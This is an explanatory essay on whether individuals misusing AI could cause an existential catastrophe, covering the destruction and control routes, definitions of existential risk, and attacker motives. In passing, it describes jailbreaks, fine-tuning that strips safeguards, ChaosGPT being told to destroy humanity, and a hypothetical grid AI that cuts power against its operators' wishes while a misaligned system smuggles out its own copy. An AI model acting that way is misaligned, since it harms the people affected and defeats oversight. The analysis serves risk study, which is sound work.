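# Whether malicious use of AI by individuals can be an existential risk, and the part played by concentration of power

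## What misuse means and how the argument runs

Misuse of artificial intelligence means deliberately causing harm with the help of an AI system. Most misuse is on the scale of ordinary crime, but some researchers ask whether one person or a small group could use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

A malicious actor is a person or small group that knowingly seeks mass harm or unchecked power over others. Such an actor might use AI to cause an existential catastrophe in two ways. In the destruction route, the actor mounts an attack that kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover. In the control route, the actor gains power over everyone else so quickly and completely that nobody can take it back. The two routes involve different motives and obstacles, and evidence for one is often not evidence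 for the other.

### One blackout, told three ways

Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid, and in the coldest week of January the power goes out and people die.

The first version of the story is a case of misuse. An engineer at the control desk wants the deaths, so he orders the system to cut the supply, and it does.

In the second case, the engineer wants the power to stay on, but the system cuts it, knowing that its operators would object. It does so because it learned an aim in training that its makers never intended, such as minimizing wear on the transformers. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

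In the third, neither the engineer nor the system intends harm. A transmission line needs repair, the system has no record of the fault, and it overloads the line and burns it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives this version as its example of a mistake. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It sorts those dangers largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. A company can restrict and monitor a hostile user, but it needs better training and oversight against a hostile system, and ordinary testing can prevent many mistakes. A fourth area, structural risk, covers harm that arises among many people, organisations and systems when no change to any single one of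 them would have prevented it. The areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, and people disagree about whether misuse and misalignment stay distinct in the worst cases.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company deciding how to police its customers, but it leaves out malicious developers, which is a serious omission for the control route. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, count designers as well as users, and call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, since designers can reshape a system however they like. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also include corporations and states. The wider sense is the right one for this question, because someone who builds the most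 capable system in the world and turns it on everyone else has misused it, even if no terms of service forbid it.

Defining misuse by intent also excludes accidents. In *Possible Futures*, an essay that maps the ways AI might turn out, Borretti (2026) describes a "Misuse Doom" in which an AI system ends the world by following its operator's orders. He includes a legitimate, government-funded laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research on a pathogen and accidentally starts a pandemic. The pandemic might kill as many people as a deliberate attack, but nobody in the story intends those deaths, so claims about what malicious people want don't apply to it.

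### What obedience leaves unsolved

Much of the research on AI safety aims to prevent failures like the second blackout. Its goal is usually intent alignment, which means that a system reliably tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. The researcher Paul Christiano, on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the core of it as a system "trying to do what we want it to do". The word "trying" matters because the system that burned out the transmission line may have been perfectly intent-aligned and still made a mistake. The word "we" matters too, since the system in the first blackout was doing exactly what the engineer wanted.

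A more obedient system would therefore have prevented the second blackout but not the first, and might even have made the first easier to cause. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an operator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that has aims of its own, so large-scale misuse seems to depend on a fair degree of alignment. They distinguish a system whose goals match the operator's at one moment from one whose goals keep matching when the operator's goals change. The second kind is safer for the operator and better suited to an elaborate plot. Their main inference is that if a sufficiently capable misaligned system could overpower humanity, so could a person whom an equally capable system obeyed.

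Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves raise a good reply. An aligned system serves the goals of some group, and the danger is to people outside that group, whose interests the system ignores. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. Borretti similarly distinguishes intent alignment, in which a system answers to an operator, from value alignment, in which it answers to an impersonal set of values. A value-aligned grid controller would have refused the engineer. So catastrophic misuse does not follow from the concept of alignment alone.

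The reply is weaker in practice than it sounds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant that a very capable system with a firm aim of resisting misuse might succeed, but they doubt that people will build one. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what paying customers ask. The techniques that give a system broad and decent goals also allow someone else to replace those goals later. Many safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, which means open to having people correct their goals, and a system that accepts correction from its makers may accept it from whoever takes their place.

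Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests because developers train them to do so, after the systems have already acquired most of their knowledge. This training usually aims to make a system helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness can conflict with the other two aims when it requires the system to withhold a true answer that the user wants. Users exploit this conflict with "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round the refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite experiments in which a very small amount of further training overwrote the safeguards, and they compare such safeguards to "a shallow behavioral gloss".

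An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (the numbers, set in training, that fix its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone with a copy can train it further to remove its refusals. Shah and colleagues list other safeguards, including monitoring for suspicious requests and restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. These work only while the model stays on the developer's machines and users have to ask for access, so they don't constrain someone running their own copy. The developer of a closed model, or a thief who steals its parameters, can also remove the refusals and bypass the other safeguards.

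### Where the worry came from

The idea of the destruction route is older than the present generation of AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, described it in a well-known *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction were hard to make. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to be large undertakings. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be within reach of individuals and small groups, because using them would require only knowledge. Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

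The control route appears in the same essay. Joy reprints a long passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make the decisions, or people keep control of them. If people keep control, a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. That elite might exterminate everyone else if it is ruthless, or keep them fed and occupied like domestic animals if it is kind. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane and wrote that we are lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning.

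Joy treated intelligent machines mainly as a hazard in themselves. He did not discuss the danger that now worries people most, which is that AI could give would-be attackers the expert knowledge they lack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper from the research organisation the Center for AI Safety, does discuss it. The paper divides the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, competitive races to deploy AI, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" systems that escape control. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, in which AI helps non-experts to make pathogens, as well as propaganda and the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents. The paper's example of such a release is ChaosGPT, a program that somebody built on the language model GPT-4 in 2023 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It collected material on nuclear weapons, posted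 some tweets and got no further. Such a program may look like a rogue system, but it is a case of misuse because a person gave it its aim.

Hendrycks and colleagues list concentration of power last under malicious use. They call it "top-down" misuse, by governments or corporations, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by terrorists and other private individuals. They argue that a government that fears AI-assisted terrorism may extend surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted few, who would then be well placed to entrench themselves. A measure that reduces the risk of destruction may therefore increase the risk that a small group takes lasting control.

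Other writers separate malicious use from concentration of power. Grey and Segerie class concentration of power as a systemic risk, among the threats that no single actor intended, and Borretti describes a separate future in which a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work) takes over the world on its operator's behalf. These writers differ partly because they have different kinds of concentration in mind. Market forces can concentrate control over AI without anybody planning it, and in that case nobody has misused AI. But a person who sets out to seize power with AI is a malicious actor on any of these definitions. Unplanned concentration still matters to the argument because it can put such a person in a position to seize power.

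### The argument in steps

Set in order, the case that misuse can be an existential risk runs as follows.

(1) An existential catastrophe is an event in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

(2) Some people want mass harm or domination, and AI gives them the ability to bring it about.

(3a) One attack by such people could end humanity; or

(3b) their misuse of AI could suddenly concentrate power in very few hands.

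(4) The rest of society could not stop them.

(5) Those who gained control in this way could make it permanent.

(6) Such control would forfeit most of what the future could hold.

Therefore a person or small group could bring about an existential catastrophe by misusing AI.

The destruction route needs only (1), (2), (3a) and (4). If everyone is dead, the loss is total, and it is permanent without further effort from the attacker. If an attack leaves survivors, (3a) already covers whether they could rebuild, since an attack they recover from has not ended anything in the sense (1) requires.

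Control, unlike destruction, has to be maintained, and tyrants die and their heirs fall out. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that regimes have often fallen when a dictator died, and they suggest that AI, which is hard to "kill", could keep a regime going after that point. This claim bears on (5), and someone who rejects it can regard an AI-backed tyranny as terrible but temporary. The control route also needs (6). In Borretti's account, what follows a takeover depends on the operator's character, and a permanent ruler who governed well might forfeit rather little. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even under a well-meaning ruler, permanently fixing values would preserve the moral errors of the time, including those that nobody has yet noticed. The destruction route needs neither premise, so refuting both (5) and (6) would leave (3a) unaffected.

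The routes share these premises, but what each premise requires depends on the route. Under (2), the destruction route requires somebody who wants nearly everyone dead, while the control route requires only somebody who wants to be in charge, which is much more common. Under (4), stopping an engineered plague requires detecting it and protecting enough people in time, while stopping a seizure of power requires armies, courts, rival states or rival AI systems to resist it successfully.

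The control route has more steps than the other route but is not necessarily less likely, because each step has to be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. A group that had used AI to defeat every opponent on Earth might find it fairly easy to stay in power, even though past dictators have managed it badly. However, nearly every premise is about what could happen, so together they show only that the final outcome is possible. A sceptic may accept all of them and still put the chance of that outcome at one in a billion.

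## When a catastrophe is existential

Premise (1) needs discussion even though it only defines a term, because the definition determines which attacks and seizures of power count as existential. Someone who defines the term differently can reject the conclusion without disputing any facts about AI.

### The standard definitions

The usual meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. The scope of a risk is personal, local or global. Its intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and a genocide is terminal for one people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life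 or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

In 2013, Bostrom revised his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anybody does, if only when the universe runs down. She also explains that the definition concerns intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because it would not be terrible if our descendants evolved into another species that lived at least as well.

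Bostrom also revised the grid in 2013, dividing severity into imperceptible, endurable and crushing, and extending scope beyond "global" to harms that affect several generations or all of them. Émile Torres, a philosopher who later became a critic of the field, explained the change in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015) with the example of ageing. Ageing kills everyone alive, which makes it global and terminal on the old grid, yet the population as a whole does not grow old and die. On the new grid, an existential risk has to be crushing for all future generations.

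Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take the form of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. In a collapse, the world loses civilisation for good. Ord's example, in an interview with Andy Fitch, is a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging forever. In a dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". His example in the same interview is "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. Extinction and collapse belong to the destruction route, and dystopia to the control route.

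"Global catastrophe" has a looser meaning. In the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used it for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They thought that ten million deaths would qualify and ten thousand would not. Other writers use a much higher threshold. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) mentions a loss of 10% of humanity. Most of these writers treat existential catastrophes as the worst kind of global catastrophe. Here the term excludes existential catastrophes and covers only disasters from which humanity can recover.

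### Why permanence draws the line

Under all these definitions, an event could kill billions of people without being existential, or be existential without killing anyone. The best-known argument for this comes from the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. People generally agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and 99%, or between 99% and 100%.

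Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. At today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if the last 80 million people die, nearly all of the civilised history that might have happened is lost.

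The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, since otherwise that war would already destroy most of the future. The second is that the future would be long and, on balance, good. The third, which philosophers dispute most, is that it matters whether future people get to exist at all. This follows easily from what Greaves calls a totalist view, on which the value of a state of affairs is the sum of the welfare in everyone's lives, but not from "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who are never born suffer no deprivation, so on person-affecting views the main difference between 99% and 100% is the death of another 80 million people. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could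 cause, not because it would prevent future births.

But one need not be a utilitarian to agree with Parfit, who thought his conclusion would also appeal to people who care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, all of which extinction would end. Greaves observes that even people who reject his view of extinction are likely to regard a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology as an existential catastrophe, since people would be alive to suffer under it. The control route may therefore rest on less disputed ethics than the destruction route. However, this argument faces a problem that Parfit also made famous. A long tyranny changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so its later subjects would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining how the tyranny wronged them.

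Requiring an existential catastrophe to be permanent is also partly a choice of emphasis. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, and then dies, after which things return to normal. With enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction, though it leaves the later future intact. She suggests that a definition might reasonably exclude such a case, because the disasters people actually fear make the whole future worse.

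### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that eight billion people are alive now and that a trillion more will live if all goes well. In one scenario, an attack kills half of the people now alive, and there is a 0.1% chance that humanity never recovers and the whole future is lost. In another, somebody takes over the world without bloodshed, and there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime would destroy half the value of every later life. If humanity recovers from the attack, or if the regime falls, assume that the future goes as well as it would have otherwise.

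| | Attack | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths now | 4 billion | none |
| Chance of permanent loss | 0.1% | 20% |
| Share of future value lost if permanent | 100% | 50% |
| Expected future loss, in lives' worth of value | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Both losses together | 5 billion | 100 billion |

The attack is incomparably worse if we count only present deaths, but the takeover is a hundred times worse if we count only the lost future, and still twenty times worse if we add the two losses together.

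This ranking doesn't require a belief in trillions of descendants. With the other figures unchanged, the two events are equal if about 40 billion people are still to be born, which would take about three centuries at the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year. The ranking is more sensitive to the assumption about how bad the regime would be. If permanent rule reduced the value of each later life by 2.5% instead of 50%, the events would again be equal, even with a trillion people to come. A critic of the control route can therefore dispute two figures, the 20% and the 50%, which correspond to premises (5) and (6).

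Neither event in the table need be an existential catastrophe when it happens. Greaves makes the idea precise by comparing the event with immediate, painless extinction. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future, meaning the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given extinction)],

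where α is a large fraction. She considers 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover reduces the expected value of the future by 10% (a 20% chance of losing half) and the attack by 0.1%, so both fall well short. What the takeover carries is a large existential *risk*. Greaves also considers a definition that looks only at what in fact follows. On that one, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the regime does turn out to be permanent, but nobody could be certain of this on the day of the coup.

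### Hard cases

If an attack killed 99% of humanity, and the survivors' descendants took a thousand years to regain today's population and technology, it would be the worst thing that has ever happened to human beings. But it would not be existential by Bostrom's test, since he classed even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passes. The delay would take up one millionth of Parfit's billion years. Someone who expected humanity to last only another two thousand years, however, would see the same delay as the loss of half the future, and could reasonably call the attack existential. Whether the harm counts as "permanent" and "drastic" therefore depends on how long one thinks humanity would otherwise have lasted.

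A tyranny that lasts three centuries is harder to classify. Bostrom wrote that "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" would be extremely horrible but endurable, by which he did not mean acceptable. The longer tyranny would last thirty times as long, and some ten generations would live and die under it. But if it then collapsed and left no lasting damage, humanity would have recovered, so it seems to count as endurable too.

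It is hard to judge whether a regime is an existential catastrophe, because how long it lasts is known only afterwards. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. She uses this case to argue that humanity's "potential" should be understood as expected value, which the dictatorship drastically reduces. Another natural reading of "potential" is the best future that is still possible, but that future is still possible under the dictatorship, so this reading absurdly implies that humanity has lost nothing. If the dictatorship were then overthrown, Greaves would describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event that improves humanity's prospects as much as an existential catastrophe worsens them.

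Two tyrannies that each lasted three centuries could thus belong to different classes, if one was unstable from the start but slow to fall and the other was likely to last forever but ended by luck.

The subjects may also be wrong about which kind they live under. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and a resistance movement still hopes to win. If the truth came out, people's expectations for the future would fall sharply. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery is only evidence of it. So she prefers to judge an event by what it would cause and set aside what it would reveal. On this approach, a takeover can be an existential catastrophe even while most of its victims believe they can win.

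Another case is a mild dictator who rules forever and treats people well. This is clearly permanent, so whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the loss is drastic. By Ord's description of dystopia it is not, since a world of contented and prosperous people has more than "little or no value". Bostrom's 2002 paper has a category that might fit better, the "shriek", in which humanity's advanced successors come to exist but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Suppose the dictator keeps the population small and forbids anyone to settle other planets. A totalist might conclude that nearly all the value of the future has been lost, although nobody alive has much to complain about. A democrat might think the loss drastic because nobody can ever again choose their rulers. Someone who cares only about the comfort of the people who live might see little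 loss at all. The facts of the case don't settle this disagreement, which also affects premise (6).

### Attacks that raise the risk

An attack from which humanity recovers can still increase existential risk if it makes a later catastrophe more likely. Ord calls anything that has this effect a risk factor. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not itself destroy humanity's potential, but countries built the atomic bomb and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War amid great-power conflict. He told Fitch that ruling out great-power war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the century's existential risk. Similarly, he finds it hard to imagine climate change destroying humanity directly, and worries more that a century of quarrels over it would leave countries less able to deal with other threats.

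Suppose the attack in the worked example also leads to a war between the surviving powers, and this war raises the chance of a later existential catastrophe by two percentage points (again an invented number). The expected future loss from the attack then rises from 1 billion lives to about 21 billion, nearly all of it from this indirect effect. The takeover is still worse on these figures, but the attack is now a large existential concern even though humanity would almost certainly survive it.

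Risk factors also connect the two routes. If an attack prompted the concentration of power that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the lasting harm would come from the government's response.

Showing that an attack could be a risk factor doesn't require showing that a pathogen could kill everyone, which is much harder. But many things are risk factors to some degree, and Ord's examples include mass unemployment. The claim is informative only when someone specifies how much the attack raises the risk and through what chain of events. It also doesn't show that misuse can *be* an existential catastrophe.

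### Whose idea of potential?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first posted the paper *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, when they worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that the standard definitions reflect a particular moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). The outlook is plainest in Bostrom's work, because his typology counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people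 would agree.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres noted that many people use the term simply for threats to the survival of the species, which is not what Bostrom means by it. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), Torres argued that the "potential" in Bostrom's definition is largely a programme of transhumanism and space settlement.

Ord's defence is that he deliberately leaves "potential" open. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before knowing what it consists of. They also think abstract wording can make matters worse by hiding an author's values, whereas Bostrom's were at least explicit. Finally, they ask how severe a loss must be, and how likely to be permanent, before it counts as existential. Greaves's α at least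 shows where such a threshold would go, though she accepts that its exact value is somewhat arbitrary.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are worth having. That would make the science clearer but, as Greaves's discussion of purely descriptive definitions shows, it would not remove the moral disagreement. People with different values will disagree either about which events are existential or, if they agree on that, about how bad those events are.

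The objection is stronger for some outcomes of AI misuse than for others. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they suggest that researchers might begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A permanent and brutal tyranny is surely one of those. Their criticism is stronger for the mild dictator, and for an attack that leaves a few million people living as foragers forever. Ord counts the foraging outcome as existential. The billions of deaths leading to it would undoubtedly be abhorrent, but Cremer and Kemp ask why the long future without industry that follows should be abhorrent to someone who values virtue, freedom or equality, and the definition alone doesn't explain why.

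### Whether the term diverts attention

Critics also complain that the category makes every other disaster look small. Bostrom's 2002 paper is open to this complaint because it describes even the worst wars and plagues so far as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. Cremer and Kemp object that on this view, money spent on recoverable catastrophes is close to wasted. Torres similarly argues that measuring disasters against an astronomically large future trivialises them.

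Bostrom's remark that endurable risks may be neither acceptable nor minor is a partial reply, but it doesn't address where money and effort should go. Ord's risk factors are a fuller reply because they give even someone concerned only with the far future a reason to prevent large recoverable harms. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this approach is more moderate, but object that it still gives priority to direct risks. They doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones, given that economists struggle to forecast growth a year ahead. They consider "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question, and would instead ask how much a given event raises the likelihood of human extinction, and by what plausible pathways.

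That is close to what Ord asks about risk factors, so the disagreement is partly about priorities. Cremer and Kemp raise a more serious objection about evidence. They warn that researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everybody will tend to favour speculative hazards, such as AI, because no data yet rule them out. This is a fair caution against giving a hazard the most attention merely because nobody has excluded it, but it gives no reason to think speculative hazards are impossible.

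Calling a risk existential can also affect what people are prepared to do about it. Cremer and Kemp's example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. They read him as arguing that the answer is extreme and ubiquitous surveillance and policing, and they warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Someone who classed only the attack as existential might accept the surveillance as a much smaller harm. But if permanent tyranny is existential too, they would have to compare the risk of such a takeover with the risk of the attack, treating both as existential.

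## Who would want to do it, and what AI adds to their abilities

Premise (2) involves claims about both motive and ability. Writers on dangerous technology have mostly studied ability, as Émile Torres complained in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Torres uses "agential risk" to mean the part of the danger that comes from the people who might use a technology.

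The article compares two imaginary worlds. In World A, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. World B has only one such weapon, and only a quarter of its people have access to it. World B is safer if we consider only the weapons and how many people have access to them. But World A is the better place to live if nobody there wants to use the weapons and a few people in World B are eager to.

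Torres developed the idea in two papers in 2018. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres tried to catalogue every kind of person or group that might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Torres also urged more concern about people who express omnicidal beliefs (a wish to see everyone dead) as dangerous technologies become easier to obtain.

### Motives

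Apocalyptic believers may think that destroying the world would fulfil a prophecy or make way for a better world. Many of them expect the faithful to survive, so they want something short of extinction, but a contagious disease could kill the faithful too.

Other people might reach the same conclusion through ideology. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine people who want to punish humanity for genocide, oppression or environmental damage, people who want AI to replace humans and make a fresh start, and people who want to end human suffering by ending human life. They mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which they date to 1991, as a precedent. But that movement asks people to stop having children, which is very different from killing anyone.

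Personal rage is more common than any of these doctrines, but it usually has a narrower target. Someone who attacks his old school tends to hate particular people or want to be remembered, which requires survivors. But Critch and Tsimerman suggest that a person who loves having power over others might regard killing everyone as the greatest expression of that power.

People who want to rule normally need somebody to rule. Hitler, Stalin and Mao caused millions of deaths without any apparent wish to end humanity. Such people belong to the control route, but a struggle for power can still kill nearly everyone. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen that only it has a vaccine for, hoping to bargain for its staff's safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

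In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres reassessed the approach and asked instead who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Luke Kemp's answer is the "Agents of Doom", his term for the powerful organisations whose ordinary work creates the hazards. Torres would combine the two approaches, which seems right, since a lone attacker who uses AI to make a weapon depends on a company that built the AI, and most such companies don't intend to hurt anyone.

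### Where lone individuals fit

Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they now run the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit whose founding Tsimerman announced in September 2026. Their taxonomy sorts events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals, or an AI system. An event that fits several categories goes into the first that applies. "Individuals" here means a fairly small group of people with AI assistants, such as a terrorist cell.

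Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people, which they compare to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Someone who released a disease to kill the people of one city, and started a pandemic that killed nearly everybody, would therefore have committed an intentional omnicide. This matters for premise (2), because the destruction route then requires only someone who wants a great many deaths and either misjudges the weapon or doesn't care how far it spreads, rather than someone who wants humanity dead.

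Their story about individuals begins with AI services that simulate the real world. Some customers commit atrocities in the simulations, then compete to commit worse ones, and talk of destroying humanity becomes a kind of joke. Several groups become serious about it. They rehearse an attack with their AI systems until they have dealt with every problem, and then carry it out.

The rehearsal is meant to answer the sensible objection that elaborate plots usually fail. If a plot needs all twenty steps to work and each has a 90% chance, the plot has only a 12% chance of success. If practice raises each step to 99%, the plot has an 82% chance. But a simulator can only remove the failures it models correctly, and nobody has data on how the world would respond to an attempt to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities to avoid and don't assign probabilities to them.

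### When ability and motive meet

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gives the most careful recent argument that AI changes the danger from individuals. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so he is warning about a product his company sells. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems do what people want and that anyone can rent one smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He then discusses Bill Joy's old fear about empowering extreme individuals.

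Large-scale destruction requires motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague is probably a highly trained molecular biologist with a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. The "disturbed loner" who does want that usually lacks the skill and discipline.

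There have been exceptions. Amodei cites Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds or more.

Aum had much that a lone attacker lacks, including thousands of followers, some with scientific training, and enough money to build its own chemical plant. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. Before the subway attack, the cult tried to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody with them. Amodei counts Aum among the skilled attackers, and making a nerve agent did take skill, but the cult was remarkably incompetent relative to its resources and Asahara's prophecies.

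An AI acting as a patient expert adviser might have corrected some of Aum's technical mistakes. It is less clear that it would have corrected the cult's other weaknesses, such as haste and followers' fear of contradicting their leader. The subway attack also seems to have been an attempt to prevent a police raid, which suggests that even a group with apocalyptic beliefs may use its weapons to deal with more immediate problems.

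None of these attackers used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because they lacked the ability. He fears that AI will remove that obstacle by guiding an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have a virologist's ability but lack the virologist's reasons for restraint.

Invented numbers can show which part of this argument matters most. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in 10,000 has the skill to start a plague and one in 10,000 wants to. If skill and malice were unrelated, about one person would have both. If malice is ten times rarer among the skilled, the expected number falls to 0.1. If AI then gives everybody the skill, all 10,000 malicious people can act, a 100,000-fold increase in capable attackers. Spreading the skill accounts for a factor of 10,000,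 and breaking the link between skill and restraint accounts for only a factor of ten. The argument would therefore still hold if virologists turned out to be as malicious as everyone else, but it would fail if AI turned out to supply only part of what a virologist can do, which laboratory trials of uplift try to measure.

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that even if an AI system could help people with a biological attack, they might not attempt one. An attacker might infect himself, and a biological weapon is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work, however good the instructions are.

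Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to spend a great deal of time and effort. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some people a new motive. He adds that people have already used language models in attacks, though not in biological ones.

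The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the objection more weight as a description of the present. He thinks people who really try to cause mass harm are rare and rather bad at it, since otherwise the world would already look very different, with or without AI. But he also thinks the damage from such attacks follows a power law, which means roughly that most do little harm while a few do vastly more than all the others combined. A long run of failures would then be poor evidence of how much harm the first success might do.

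Mowshowitz makes a good point about disasters in general, but extending a power law to extinction requires further argument. Suppose the chance of killing at least a given number of people falls tenfold whenever that number rises tenfold. An attack with a one in ten chance of killing at least a thousand people then has a one in 10,000 chance of killing at least a million, and about a one in 100 million chance of killing ten billion. The world has fewer than ten billion people, and long before deaths reached that number, extinction would depend on whether the last survivors were on islands, in submarines or behind closed borders, which smaller attacks reveal little about.

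Amodei thinks people probably won't carry out biological attacks as soon as they become widely possible. He worries about the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", and fears a major attack that could kill millions of people or more. That would be a global catastrophe, but most attacks on that scale would not be existential.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose there are 1,000 people in the world who might attempt a mass-casualty attack with AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying in any given year. If *n* people each have a chance *p* of trying, and they act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

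1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over five years it is more than 99%, even though each person would almost certainly have done nothing. The chance of an attempt in the first month is only about 8%, so someone who expected an attempt within a few years could still sensibly make Amodei's bet.

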